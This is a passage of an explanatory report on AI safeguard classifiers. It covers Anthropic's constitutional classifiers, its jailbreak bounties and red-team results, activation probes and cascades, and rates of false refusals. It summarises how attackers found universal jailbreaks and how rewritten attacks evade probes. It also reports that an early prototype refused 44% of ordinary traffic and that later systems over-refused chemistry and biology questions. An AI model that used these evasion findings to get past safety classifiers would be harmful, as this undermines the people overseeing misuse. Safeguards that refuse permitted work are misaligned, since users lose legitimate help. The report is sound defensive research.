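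Labelling whole answers also creates a problem for their openings. Anthropic's 2026 follow-up paper considers two answers that share a harmless opening, but only one of them later turns harmful. The opening is labelled 1 in that answer and 0 in the other, so ordinary cross-entropy pushes its score towards 0.5. The running maximum reduces this effect, because a raised score early in a harmless answer adds to the loss at every later token. If the opening is as long as what follows, and the classifier is sure of the harmful ending once it appears, the best score for the opening is one third. That is still high for harmless text, and Anthropic used a different loss for the activation probes it built later.

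A streaming classifier can also stop an answer too late, after the harmful part has reached the user. Anthropic checked for this in outputs from 10,000 jailbreak attempts, of which the system blocked 96.7%. For each answer that the output classifier had stopped, the researchers kept only the text up to the token where the classifier's score crossed the threshold. A language model judged that 117 of these fragments, or 1.17% of the attempts, already contained harmful information. Adding the 3.3% that the system never blocked gives an upper limit of about 4.5% on the share of attempts that yielded harmful information.

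### The bounty programme

For the first large test, Anthropic offered to pay people who could break a prototype classifier system guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It received 800 applications and invited 405 people, most of whom had some experience of jailbreaking. The researchers count 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Anthropic told participants how the system was built, and each had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, ideally with one strategy. Anthropic paid out $95,000 over two months.

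The researchers had to estimate the hours of work from usage logs. They divided the logs into time slots and counted the slots in which each person had sent a query. They chose the slot length by matching the totals to hours that 69 participants had reported in a survey. The mean estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000 hours" in Anthropic's announcements comes from the bottom of that interval. Participants may have overstated their hours, which would make the estimate too high.

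A language model graded the answers against a rubric for each question. To make a rubric, Anthropic had helpful-only models answer the question five times, then had a language model extract the key technical points and merge them into a list, usually of 8 to 18 topics. An answer scored one point for each topic it touched on, and passed if it reached half the average score of the helpful-only answers. On one question with 12 topics, the helpful-only answers averaged 9.2, so five topics were enough to pass.

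Participants submitted 113 reports. The researchers excluded 28 that were invalid, off the subject or replaced by a resubmission, and analysed the other 85. After Anthropic discounted one apparent success caused by a programming error, no report had answered all ten questions, even with half the detail of a helpful-only answer. Nine had answered more than six at that standard. When full detail was required, no report answered more than five, though the best participant answered six across several reports. Over 30 reports passed on the easiest question and only four on the hardest.

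Anthropic concluded that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but that depends on the definition. The paper describes a universal jailbreak as one that works on the "vast majority" of questions in a domain, while the bounty counted only those that worked on all ten questions. At half detail, some of the nine best reports might qualify under the paper's looser wording. By 2026, Anthropic held its own systems to a stricter standard, counting an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five out of eight questions at half detail.

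The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, which made it far too cautious to use. A classifier that refuses so much should be hard to jailbreak, so although the bounty is good evidence that trained classifiers can make universal jailbreaks rare, it can't establish that a version customers could use would do the same.

### What the rubrics could miss

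Anthropic argues that its rubrics made attackers look more successful than they were. Answers were scored on whether they mentioned certain topics, so a long, general answer could score well without giving usable instructions. One submission covered 8 of 12 topics without naming the dangerous substance in the question. The researchers read it and judged it less useful to an attacker than an unrestricted model's answer. Many of the highest-scoring reports were like this, and the researchers considered the grading, not the classifiers, the weakest part of the test.

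This supports Anthropic's case less than it first appears to. Participants earned money for passing the rubric, so many focused on satisfying it. An unknown share of the 4,720 hours went into writing questions to draw out the rubric's topics, and that time is weak evidence of how the classifiers would fare against someone who needed working instructions. Participants also had no financial reason to seek more detail once they had reached half.

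Rubric grading can also miss harm, and Anthropic acknowledges this risk as well as the risk of false alarms. The rubrics' topics come from a language model's own answers, so a jailbreak that produced a sound method missing from those answers could get a low score. Both kinds of error are hard to measure without experts who check whether the instructions would work, and few people can responsibly do that for weapons.

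### The contribution of each layer

The table again shows the results of Anthropic's test on a random tenth of the bounty prompts, graded at half detail, along with the share of the remaining successes that each new layer removed.

| System | Successful prompts | Removed by the added layer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | about 16% | |
| With refusal training | about 14% | about one-eighth |
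| With an input classifier as well | 2% | about six-sevenths |
| With input and output classifiers | 0.5% | about three-quarters |

The helpful-only model probably scored only 16% because participants had reworded so many of their questions. It may well have answered most of the prompts, but an answer to a reworded question could score too low against a rubric written for the original. Since 84% of the prompts failed even without safeguards, the 0.5% is best compared with the 16%. By that measure, the three layers together stopped about 97% of the prompts that could have worked.

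The output classifier checked only what the input classifier had let through, so its smaller contribution doesn't show that it's the weaker of the two. It might have caught many of the same prompts by itself, but the table doesn't include a version with an output classifier alone.

### A smaller classifier on unfamiliar attacks

The prototype used classifiers as large as the model they guarded. For the next version, Anthropic fine-tuned both classifiers from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the chemical weapons constitution described above. Anthropic also greatly expanded the permitted categories, added training data and transformations, and adjusted the thresholds. These classifiers guarded a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

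This time, software generated the attacks. The researchers combined published jailbreaks, others their own red team had found, and changes such as translation, then applied these combinations to ten questions about chemical weapons. They also set apart 5,681 attacks built from techniques that had not been used in data augmentation.

In this test, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. No single transformation got answers to all ten questions. The paper gives these results for held-out attacks, while Anthropic's summary describes a set of 10,000 prompts, so the 4.4% rate may also include some familiar techniques. The standard for success also differed from the bounty's. An answer had to cover only a quarter of the usual topics, with a minimum of two, but a further check had to confirm that it addressed the original question. The success rates from the two tests can't be compared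 directly.

Output classifiers did slightly better on unfamiliar attacks than on familiar ones. Anthropic offers two explanations. An attack that is new to the input classifier may still produce an answer similar to those the output classifier was trained on. The unfamiliar attacks also tended to make the guarded model less coherent, and incoherent answers may be easier to recognise as suspicious.

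The researchers compared their classifiers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was prompted to act as a classifier but not specially trained for it. They tested Sonnet with plain instructions, with reasoning before its answer, and with 32 worked examples. The trained Haiku classifiers stopped more attacks than any of these three versions, at a lower cost and with fewer added refusals. Putting the policy in the prompt, as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard does, is more flexible, but in this test a smaller model trained on one policy did better than a larger model given the policy only in its prompt. The comparison somewhat favours the trained classifiers, since Anthropic designed the attacks, the training data and the competing prompts.

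Anthropic put the added compute at 23.7% of the compute used to run the guarded model. Around 97% of the addition comes from the input classifier, which reads the prompts, because both classifiers use the same compute per token and prompts are much longer than answers. In a sample of Claude.ai traffic, the average prompt, including the earlier conversation and any documents, was about 19,300 tokens and the average answer about 600. The classifiers caused additional refusals in 0.38% of ordinary conversations.

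### The public demo and a later retest

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by the classifiers in an online demo. Participants had to pass eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. On the opening day, SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks* (2025) quoted Alex Robey, who studies jailbreaks at Carnegie Mellon University, as saying the method was "at the frontier of blocking harmful queries".

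Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 messages and about 3,700 hours of work. All 339 passed the first question, so the count seems to leave out anyone who tried it and failed. Four participants passed all eight levels. Anthropic judged that one had a universal jailbreak and that another came close but had to supply parts of an answer and adapt the attack for some questions. The other two used more than one strategy to get answers to every question. The four shared $55,000.

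Accounts of the demo differ on whether anyone found a universal jailbreak. The Decoder (2025) reported the first complete pass and a statement by Anthropic's Jan Leike that no universal jailbreak had been found, which was true for only a few days. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026) mentions one universal jailbreak but attributes it to a bug bounty. The demo did offer prizes, but it was separate from the two-month programme in which nobody got answers to all ten questions.

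The demo made some things easier for attackers than they would be in practice. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have investigated persistent attackers and retrained the classifiers. The grader refused to assess about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for the fourth question. Rerunning it would have changed the outcome for only 0.26% of all submissions, and the company regraded the two participants who had stalled at the last level.

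Stronger evidence against the original result came later. Anthropic built another system on the 2025 pattern, with separate input and output classifiers, to guard Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and paid people to attack it. In 695,000 queries they found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, or about one per 53,000 queries. Four of these got the model to answer all eight target questions at half detail or better, and the attackers reported that these four took an average of 27 hours each. Different refusal thresholds probably explain part of the difference from the bounty results. Anthropic had set this system to refuse 0.1% of conversations in a public collection of chatbot logs, whereas the bounty prototype refused almost half of all traffic.

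In Communications of the ACM's *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks*, Mrinank Sharma, the 2025 paper's first author, says that no security system is perfect and that what matters is how much effort an attack takes. Twenty-seven hours, less than a working week, is enough to deter a casual user but not a determined group, which needs to find a universal jailbreak only once and can then share it. However, the people who found these four universal jailbreaks were skilled and had a grader to check whether they had succeeded. A novice working alone would have neither advantage and might lose their account well before 27 hours had passed.

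## Reading the whole exchange, staged screening and activation probes

In January 2026, Anthropic published a redesign called *Constitutional Classifiers++*. In retests, Anthropic had found that separate input and output classifiers miss harm that is visible only when a classifier reads the prompt and answer together, so the new system checks both at once. To limit the extra compute this takes, Anthropic added two components. A cascade sends only suspicious exchanges to the more compute-intensive classifier, and an activation probe reuses calculations that the guarded model has already done.

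The attacks that got past the older system often made the guarded model less competent. Anthropic tested two of them on Claude Opus 4 using GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions on which guessing scores 25%. The model's score fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other. Someone who gets past the classifiers this way may well receive instructions with serious mistakes. But the size of the drop varied a lot between the two attacks, and Anthropic expects that attackers could find others that reduce the model's competence less.

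### The exchange classifier

A reply such as "use the second one, but double the amount" could be about paint or poison. An output classifier that receives only the reply cannot distinguish the two, whereas an exchange classifier also receives the question.

The exchange classifier first checks the prompt alone, as an input classifier would. Once the guarded model starts writing, the classifier checks each new batch of tokens together with the conversation so far. Processing a long prompt again for every batch would take a lot of computation, so the system stores its calculations for the prompt and reuses them.

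Anthropic built its exchange classifier by giving its usual input classifier, fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model's answer as well as the user's prompt. This required no special training method. A developer could keep a separate output classifier as an extra layer, but Anthropic tested the exchange classifier alone.

Paid attackers then tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They found two high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, less than half the rate for the older design. Only one attack got answers to all eight questions, and its author reported spending 100 hours on it, compared with an average of 27 hours for the four such attacks on the older design. The two systems guarded different models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Anthropic thinks this mattered little because it found in 2025 that robustness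 depends mainly on the classifiers.

The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the pair it replaced. A model the size of Haiku now checked the answers instead of a smaller one.

### The cascade and its arithmetic

Many false positives are acceptable in the first stage of a cascade, because a flag at that point only uses some compute and the user never notices it.

Suppose the second-stage classifier costs 1 unit per exchange. If the first stage costs $c$ units and escalates a share $e$ of traffic, the average cost per exchange is

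$$C = c + e$$

Anthropic's first version used a first-stage model that was about a third of the size of the second, used about a third of the compute, and escalated roughly 10% of traffic. If the second stage uses one unit of compute per exchange, the system averaged 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, and the first stage accounted for 77% of that. Halving the escalation rate would save only 0.05 units, and eliminating escalation would still leave 0.33, so any large further saving had to come from a first stage that used less compute.

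| First stage | Cost of first stage | Share escalated | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (second-stage classifier reads everything) | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Classifier a third of the size | 0.33 | 10% | 0.43 |
| Activation probe | almost 0 | 5.5% | about 0.055 |

Replacing the small classifier with a probe that uses nearly no compute reduces the total compute from 0.43 to about 0.055, a factor of roughly eight. Anthropic reports the same ratio for its real systems.

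The first cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, a larger saving than the table implies. Anthropic had also moved to newer models and made the surrounding software more efficient. It attributes a threefold saving to the updated second-stage classifier alone. Multiplying that by the saving in the table would give about a sevenfold saving, so the published figures aren't fully consistent.

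A cascade's second stage cannot catch attacks that the first stage misses. If the first stage escalates 98% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those, the system stops only about 93%. Anthropic therefore set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from its own red-teaming.

Developers can also choose what the first stage tests for. According to Anthropic, the first stage of OpenAI's cascade checks whether a conversation is about a dangerous subject such as biology, while Anthropic's checks for signs of a jailbreak. A topic filter sends all biology conversations, including students' homework, to the second stage, so it uses a lot of compute on a service with many biologists.

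### The activation probe

To produce each token, a language model passes numbers through a series of layers. The numbers that come out of each layer are called activations, and the model normally discards them once it has used them. An activation probe is a small linear classifier that takes them as its input. At token $t$ it calculates

$$z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b, \qquad p_t = \sigma(z_t)$$

where $\psi_t$ is the list of activations, $W$ contains one learned weight for each of them, and $b$ is a constant. The raw score $z_t$, called a logit, is positive when the probe considers harm more likely than not. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ converts it to a probability.

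Anthropic illustrates how much computation a probe needs with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The model has 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, so the probe scores one token with about 377,000 arithmetic operations. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many.

**Smoothing.** A single unusual word can produce a very high logit in a harmless text. During training, Anthropic therefore averages the logits of the latest 16 tokens:

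$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

If one token has a logit of +8 and the 15 before it have −2, the average is −1.4 and the estimated probability of harm is 0.20. Without smoothing, the same token would give a probability above 0.999. The probe still responds to sustained evidence, since 16 tokens in a row at +2 average +2, which gives a probability of 0.88. In Anthropic's tests, a window of about 16 tokens worked best, and much longer windows made the probe worse. In use, the system replaces the window with an exponential moving average, which updates a running average with each new logit and stores only that one number between tokens.

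**The softmax-weighted loss.** Anthropic's 2025 loss only partly solved the problem of harmless openings in exchanges labelled harmful. The new loss gives each position a weight that depends on the probe's own score there:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

The setting $\tau$ controls how unequal the weights are, and Anthropic used $\tau = 1$. The table applies the formula to two invented exchanges, each shortened to four positions.

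| Exchange | Smoothed logits | Loss with equal weights | Softmax-weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful after a harmless opening | −4, −4, +3, +3 | 2.03 | 0.05 |
| Harmless, with one false alarm | −4, −4, +3, −4 | 0.78 | 3.04 |

In the harmful exchange, the probe scores every position correctly, but equal weights still produce a large loss, almost all of it from the opening. The softmax weights give the two opening positions together less than 0.1% of the total weight, so the probe can score them as harmless while adding almost nothing to the loss.

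In the harmless exchange, the false alarm at the third position receives over 99% of the weight, and the loss rises from 0.78 to 3.04. That penalty suits a streaming classifier, because a single alarm can cut off an answer. The probe also can't reduce its loss by giving a harmful exchange low scores throughout. The weights always add up to 1, so four logits of −4 would produce a loss of about 4.

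Anthropic tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 stored exchanges from human red-teaming. Every classifier in the test was set to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. The probe let through about 1.4% of attacks when it used activations from all the model's layers, and it did worse with fewer layers. It outperformed the small external classifier from the first cascade and did nearly as well as the larger one, which Anthropic had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. Removing either the smoothing or the softmax weights increased the share of successful attacks, and removing both increased it most.

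However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the external classifiers did. Matching the refusal rates on WildChat wouldn't reveal this difference, presumably because general chat logs contain little specialist science. This is a good reason to use the probe as a first stage and refuse only after another classifier has also scored the exchange.

### Combining the probe with a classifier

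In the final system, the probe scores every exchange as the answer appears. Once its score passes a threshold, the system calls a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two logits:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The logits in the next table are invented. In this example, the probe escalates all three exchanges, and the system stops any answer with a final score above 0.

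| Exchange | Probe | Classifier | Final score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry homework | +2.0 | −3.0 | −0.25 | Allowed |
| Well-disguised attack | +2.0 | −1.0 | +0.65 | Stopped |
| More obvious attack | +0.5 | +3.0 | +1.63 | Stopped |

The classifier alone would have allowed the disguised attack, and the probe alone would have stopped the homework.

On the stored attacks, the probe and the Haiku classifier together did much better than either alone. Combining the Haiku classifier with the smaller external classifier helped only a little. Anthropic attributes the difference to how strongly each pair's scores were correlated. The two external classifiers' scores ranked the attacks more similarly than those of the probe and the Haiku classifier did.

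Averaging helps most when errors are unrelated, because one classifier's mistake is then less likely to coincide with the other's. If two classifiers have errors of equal variance $s^2$ and correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average error is

$$\frac{s^2(1+\rho)}{2}$$

Averaging the two scores removes only 5% of the variance at a correlation of 0.9, compared with 25% at a correlation of 0.5. These correlations are invented, but they show why a second classifier with similar blind spots adds so little. The two external classifiers are language models that take the same text as input and were trained on the same examples. The probe was also trained on those examples, but its input is the guarded model's activations.

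The probe probably detects something that the external classifier misses, because combining the two wouldn't have improved the result this much if the low correlation came only from noise in the probe's scores. Anthropic chose the best mixture of each pair using the same attacks on which it reported the results, which inflates the results for every combination. This hardly matters for the probe and the Haiku classifier, because an equal mixture did almost as well.

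In this offline test, the cascade was more robust than the Haiku classifier alone and used a hundredth of the compute, which corresponds to escalating about 1% of exchanges. Anthropic then ran the final system in the background on live conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The saving there was smaller, about 18-fold, because the probe escalated 5.5% of the traffic.

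### Four systems compared

Anthropic measures robustness by the high-risk vulnerability discovery rate, which is the number of high-risk vulnerabilities divided by the number of queries the attackers sent. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that worked on more than five of the eight questions at half detail. The query count includes only participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to leave out people who joined for free access to the model. The table gives the rate per million queries, and compute as a percentage of what the older pair of classifiers used.

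| System | Guarded model | Compute | Vulnerabilities found | Queries | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 |

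All four refused less than 0.1% of live traffic, so the later systems' robustness didn't come from refusing far more often. The clearest result is the saving in compute. The 3.5% is a share of the older classifiers' compute. Anthropic had put the first constitutional classifiers at 23.7% of the guarded model's compute, and 3.5% of that is about 0.8%. Anthropic reports roughly 1% for the final system on Claude Opus 4 traffic.

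The discovery rates are less certain, since the last three are based on eight vulnerabilities in total and the tests changed. Starting with the two-stage system, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with their grading rubrics, and raised the top reward to $35,000. These changes should have helped the attackers, which would make the later systems look weaker than they are. But sending queries also no longer used up participants' credits. If they sent more speculative queries as a result, the rate would fall even if the system were no harder to break. In the last test they sent 198,000 queries in an estimated 1,736 hours, or nearly two a minute.

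No participant in the bounty for the two-stage system found an attack that answered all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. However, Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final system's bounty also produced no universal jailbreak, and its one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, but the earlier bounty missed jailbreaks that experts found, which weakens this evidence of robustness. The final system may still be harder to break, since it combines two different sources of evidence, but showing that would require the same kind of expert attack on it.

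### Probes at Google and OpenAI

Google has also put misuse probes into versions of Gemini that the public uses. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that check prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not its answers, for attempts to get help with cyberattacks. The main difficulty was prompt length, because the researchers wanted to train on short prompts but Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens.

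A simple linear probe averages its logits over the whole prompt. If 100 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt score +5 and the rest score −2, the average is almost exactly −2, and the probe misses the harmful request. Taking the highest score in the prompt avoids this dilution but gives the probe many more chances to raise a false alarm. If each short window of text had a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, a harmless prompt with 90,000 independent windows would trigger at least one about 9% of the time.

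Google's preferred design calculates a weighted average within each window of 10 tokens, using learned weights, and then takes the highest average. The table compares it with two linear probes and with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted as a classifier.

| Classifier | Harmless long prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
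|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of whole prompt | 0.5% | 11.4% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 13.6% | 16.8% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 14.2% |
| Google's window probe | 1.2% | 6.7% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.7% | 14.1% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

The window probe handles long prompts well even though it was trained on short ones. Training a probe directly on long prompts gave Google a similar result but cost 22 times as much. The window probe also made fewer mistakes than Gemini on the harmless security questions, which include requests to explain well-known breaches, much like the student's question about malware.

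Google's linear probe with a moving average resembles Anthropic's and had a 13.6% false-positive rate on long prompts. That rate seems worrying but doesn't apply directly to Anthropic's probe, because Google trained its probe without Anthropic's softmax-weighted loss. Anthropic's own comparison of probes and external classifiers can't show whether its probe has the same problem, because Anthropic cut the stored exchanges to 20,000 tokens.

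Google's results give little support to Anthropic's argument that attackers will find it much harder to manipulate a model's activations than its output. The window probe missed 42.5% of attacks that a language model had rewritten to avoid detection, about twice as many as the prompted Gemini. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Their probes read only the prompt, whereas Anthropic's also reads the answer, where a disguised request may be easier to recognise.

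Google's cascade uses two thresholds. It accepts the probe's verdict when the score is very low or very high, and sends the cases in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Anthropic's system always runs the external classifier before refusing. With about 8% of prompts sent to Flash, Google's cascade made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or Flash alone, and a cheaper setting outperformed Flash at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error are wide. False alarms on ordinary prompts are also weighted ten times as heavily as missed attacks, so a developer more worried about attacks might choose differently.

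Anthropic extended its own probes to cyber misuse in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was using them to flag possible misuse while Claude generates a response, and could also block traffic it identified as malicious.

OpenAI followed in July. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), "activation classifiers" monitor the two more capable models in the GPT-5.6 family, Sol and Terra, and can stop an unsafe answer during generation. NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, says the stream pauses while a separate check decides whether to block the answer or let it continue. That would make it another cascade, with the probe as the first stage. OpenAI says that Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, but this figure covers all the safeguards together, not the activation classifiers alone. In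 September, OpenAI said it had built on the same improvements for Astra.

Probes create a maintenance problem that external classifiers avoid. A probe's weights fit the activations of one model, and an update to that model can change what those activations mean. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) cites an experiment by Das and Fioretto, who trained probes on one version of the open model Qwen2.5-7B and applied them to the version fine-tuned to follow instructions. Accuracy fell at most layers, and they advise developers to retrain probes after fine-tuning and to reset thresholds after model updates. For the same pair of models, the 2026 paper found that the false-positive rate at the old threshold changed by no more than a factor of two. Even a change of that size would matter to a company that has tuned its safeguards to refuse only a few hundredths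 of a per cent of traffic.

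## How often harmless requests are refused, and why

How often a safeguard classifier refuses harmless requests depends partly on how well it distinguishes them from attacks and partly on the threshold its developer sets. Published refusal rates for Anthropic's constitutional classifiers range from 0.036% to 44%, but the classifiers varied in quality and the rates don't all measure the same thing.

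### Setting the threshold

For its 2025 chemical weapons classifiers, Anthropic chose the pair of input and output thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits:

- On WildChat conversations with several turns, the classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the share that the system refused without them.
- On single prompts from WildChat, the whole system could refuse at most 5%.
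- On OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the classifiers could add at most 5 points.

The table applies this rule to four invented pairs of thresholds.

| Input and output thresholds | Jailbreaks caught | Added refusals, WildChat conversations | Total refusals, WildChat single prompts | Added refusals, OR-Bench | Within all limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 98% | 0.9 points | 6.0% | 9.0 points | No |
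| 0.4 and 0.5 | 96% | 0.4 points | 4.3% | 5.6 points | No |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 95% | 0.4 points | 4.1% | 4.8 points | Yes |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 91% | 0.1 points | 3.2% | 1.5 points | Yes |

The rule selects 0.5 and 0.5. The last pair would add only a quarter as many refusals in ordinary conversations, but its jailbreak detection rate would be four points lower. The rule doesn't account for this trade-off because it doesn't penalize false refusals below the limit. Under such a rule, the false refusal rate tends to end up at the limit. The second pair fails only on OR-Bench, so the outcome also depends on which harmless prompts the developer chose to test.

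A developer can instead put a price on each false refusal. Chen (2026), in *COGNIT-Guard*, does this for a cascade that screens legal and compliance questions in Chinese. The threshold there decides which questions go from a fast classifier to a slower one, and Chen picks the value that minimises

$$\text{errors} + \gamma \times \text{false positives}$$

on a validation set, subject to a limit on delay. A false positive already counts once as an error, so with $\gamma$ above 1 it costs more than twice as much as a missed violation. That may suit a compliance service, where a miss does limited damage. For weapons, a developer would probably weight the errors the other way, and would then need a separate limit to keep the product usable.

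In most of its 2026 experiments, Anthropic first set classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. This makes classifiers easy to compare, but the rate only roughly predicts how much real traffic they refuse. Two systems set this way refused 0.073% and 0.038% of live traffic.

### From 44% to 0.05%

| System | Published rate | What the rate measures |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty prototype, 2025 | 44% | Share of Claude.ai traffic refused, with a policy on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
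| Improved classifiers, 2025 | 1.74% | The same, with the same policy |
| Chemical weapons classifiers, 2025 | 0.38 points | Increase in refusals across 5,000 Claude.ai conversations |
| Separate input and output classifiers, retested for the 2026 paper | 0.073% | Share of live traffic refused |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | Share of live traffic refused |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | Share of live traffic refused |
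| Probe, then probe and classifier | 0.050% | Share of live queries flagged in December 2025, while the system ran in the background |

The fall from 44% to 1.74% is the most informative step, because the policy stayed the same. Anthropic ran a sample of the bounty prompts against the improved classifiers, and fewer succeeded than against the prototype. The prototype's extra refusals therefore gave no extra protection, at least on those prompts. The comparison somewhat favors the new version, because the attackers had written their prompts to beat the prototype.

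The 0.38-point increase is for a policy covering only chemical weapons, which is narrower than the policy behind the 1.74% figure. It corresponds to 19 of the 5,000 conversations. Anthropic calls the increase statistically insignificant, meaning that chance could produce a gap that large between two separate samples. However, a classifier can only add to the model's own refusals. If Anthropic ran both systems on the same conversations, as seems likely, the 19 are real additional refusals, and only their rate in all traffic is uncertain. Based on a sample of this size, that rate is roughly 0.2% to 0.6%.

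Anthropic presents the fall from that 0.38% to 0.05% in 2026 as a large improvement, but much of it could come from a change of unit. The older figure is per conversation and the newer one is per query. If a conversation contains eight queries and flags on them are independent, a rate of 0.05% per query is about 0.4% per conversation. The newer system also covers biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which makes the improvement look even better.

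It is fairer to compare the newest system with the older design's rate of 0.073%, which Anthropic measured in the same paper. The newest system's rate is about a third lower. It still refuses more than the two systems that came between them, by about 1.4 requests in every 10,000 compared with the two-stage cascade. The probe may be responsible, since Anthropic found that it flags more harmless scientific requests than external classifiers do. The systems also guarded different Claude models, whose users may ask different things, and that alone could explain a gap this small.

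### Why almost every flag can be wrong

These live rates all include both correct and mistaken flags. When a kind of misuse is rare, nearly all flags for it will be mistaken, even if the classifier is very good.

Suppose that 10 of 10 million exchanges are harmful, that the classifier catches 95% of harmful exchanges, and that it flags 0.05% of all traffic. It raises 5,000 flags, of which on average 9.5 are right. The general formula is

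$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{recall} \times \text{base rate}}{\text{flag rate}}$$

where the base rate is the share of all exchanges that are harmful. Here it gives 0.95 × 0.000001 / 0.0005 = 0.0019, or about 0.2%. The next table changes only the number of harmful exchanges.

| Harmful exchanges in 10 million | Correct flags | All flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 5,000 | 0.19% |
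| 100 | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 5,000 | 19% |

About 2,600 of the 10 million exchanges would have to be harmful for half the flags to be right. The true number is unknown, and it presumably differs between a general chat service and one that biologists use.

The precision in the first row is 0.2%, so 998 of every 1,000 flagged exchanges would be harmless, and a single flag isn't a good reason to close an account. But the flagged exchanges are still 1,900 times as likely to be harmful as a random exchange, which makes them worth a closer look by a person or a more expensive model.

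Even if the developer tightened the classifier enough to cut the flag rate a hundredfold without losing any recall, about 40 of the remaining 50 flags would still be wrong. The low base rate also makes the flag rate a good estimate of the false-positive rate. In the first row, the false-positive rate is about 0.0499% and the flag rate is 0.05%. Developers can therefore learn roughly how often they refuse harmless requests without labelling any traffic, as long as harmful requests really are that rare.

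### Who receives the refusals

An average over all traffic doesn't show how unevenly refusals are spread across subjects. If biology makes up 1% of the 10 million exchanges and accounts for every flag, then 5,000 of 100,000 biology exchanges are flagged, or 5%, and people who ask about cooking or tax see no refusals. If biology accounts for only half the flags, its rate is 2.5%, which is fifty times the published average.

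The unit matters as much as the subject. At a rate of 0.05% per exchange, the chance of at least one refusal in a session of 100 exchanges is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0005)^{100} \approx 4.9\%$$

if the flags are independent. For the biologists in the example, who face a rate of 5% per exchange, the chance reaches 64% after only 20 exchanges. Real flags are unlikely to be independent. An exchange classifier reads the conversation so far each time, so a passage that triggers one flag can trigger another when the user carries on. At a given overall rate, this clustering means that fewer sessions contain a refusal, but those that do contain several.

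Refusals concentrate near the restricted subject, as measurements on chemistry confirm. Anthropic used a language model to pick 1,000 WildChat queries about chemistry. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 3.6% of them by itself, and the chemical weapons classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase in refusals they caused in general traffic. Anthropic screened the queries only for whether they concerned chemistry, so a few of the classifiers' 34 blocks may have been correct.

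The same classifiers made more mistakes on harder questions. They wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, but 26.05% of those in the graduate-level GPQA. Anthropic attributes the difference to the classifiers' limited understanding of advanced chemistry. In support, it found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at equal robustness. But it made that comparison at only 20% robustness, so the trend may not hold at the much higher level a deployed system needs.

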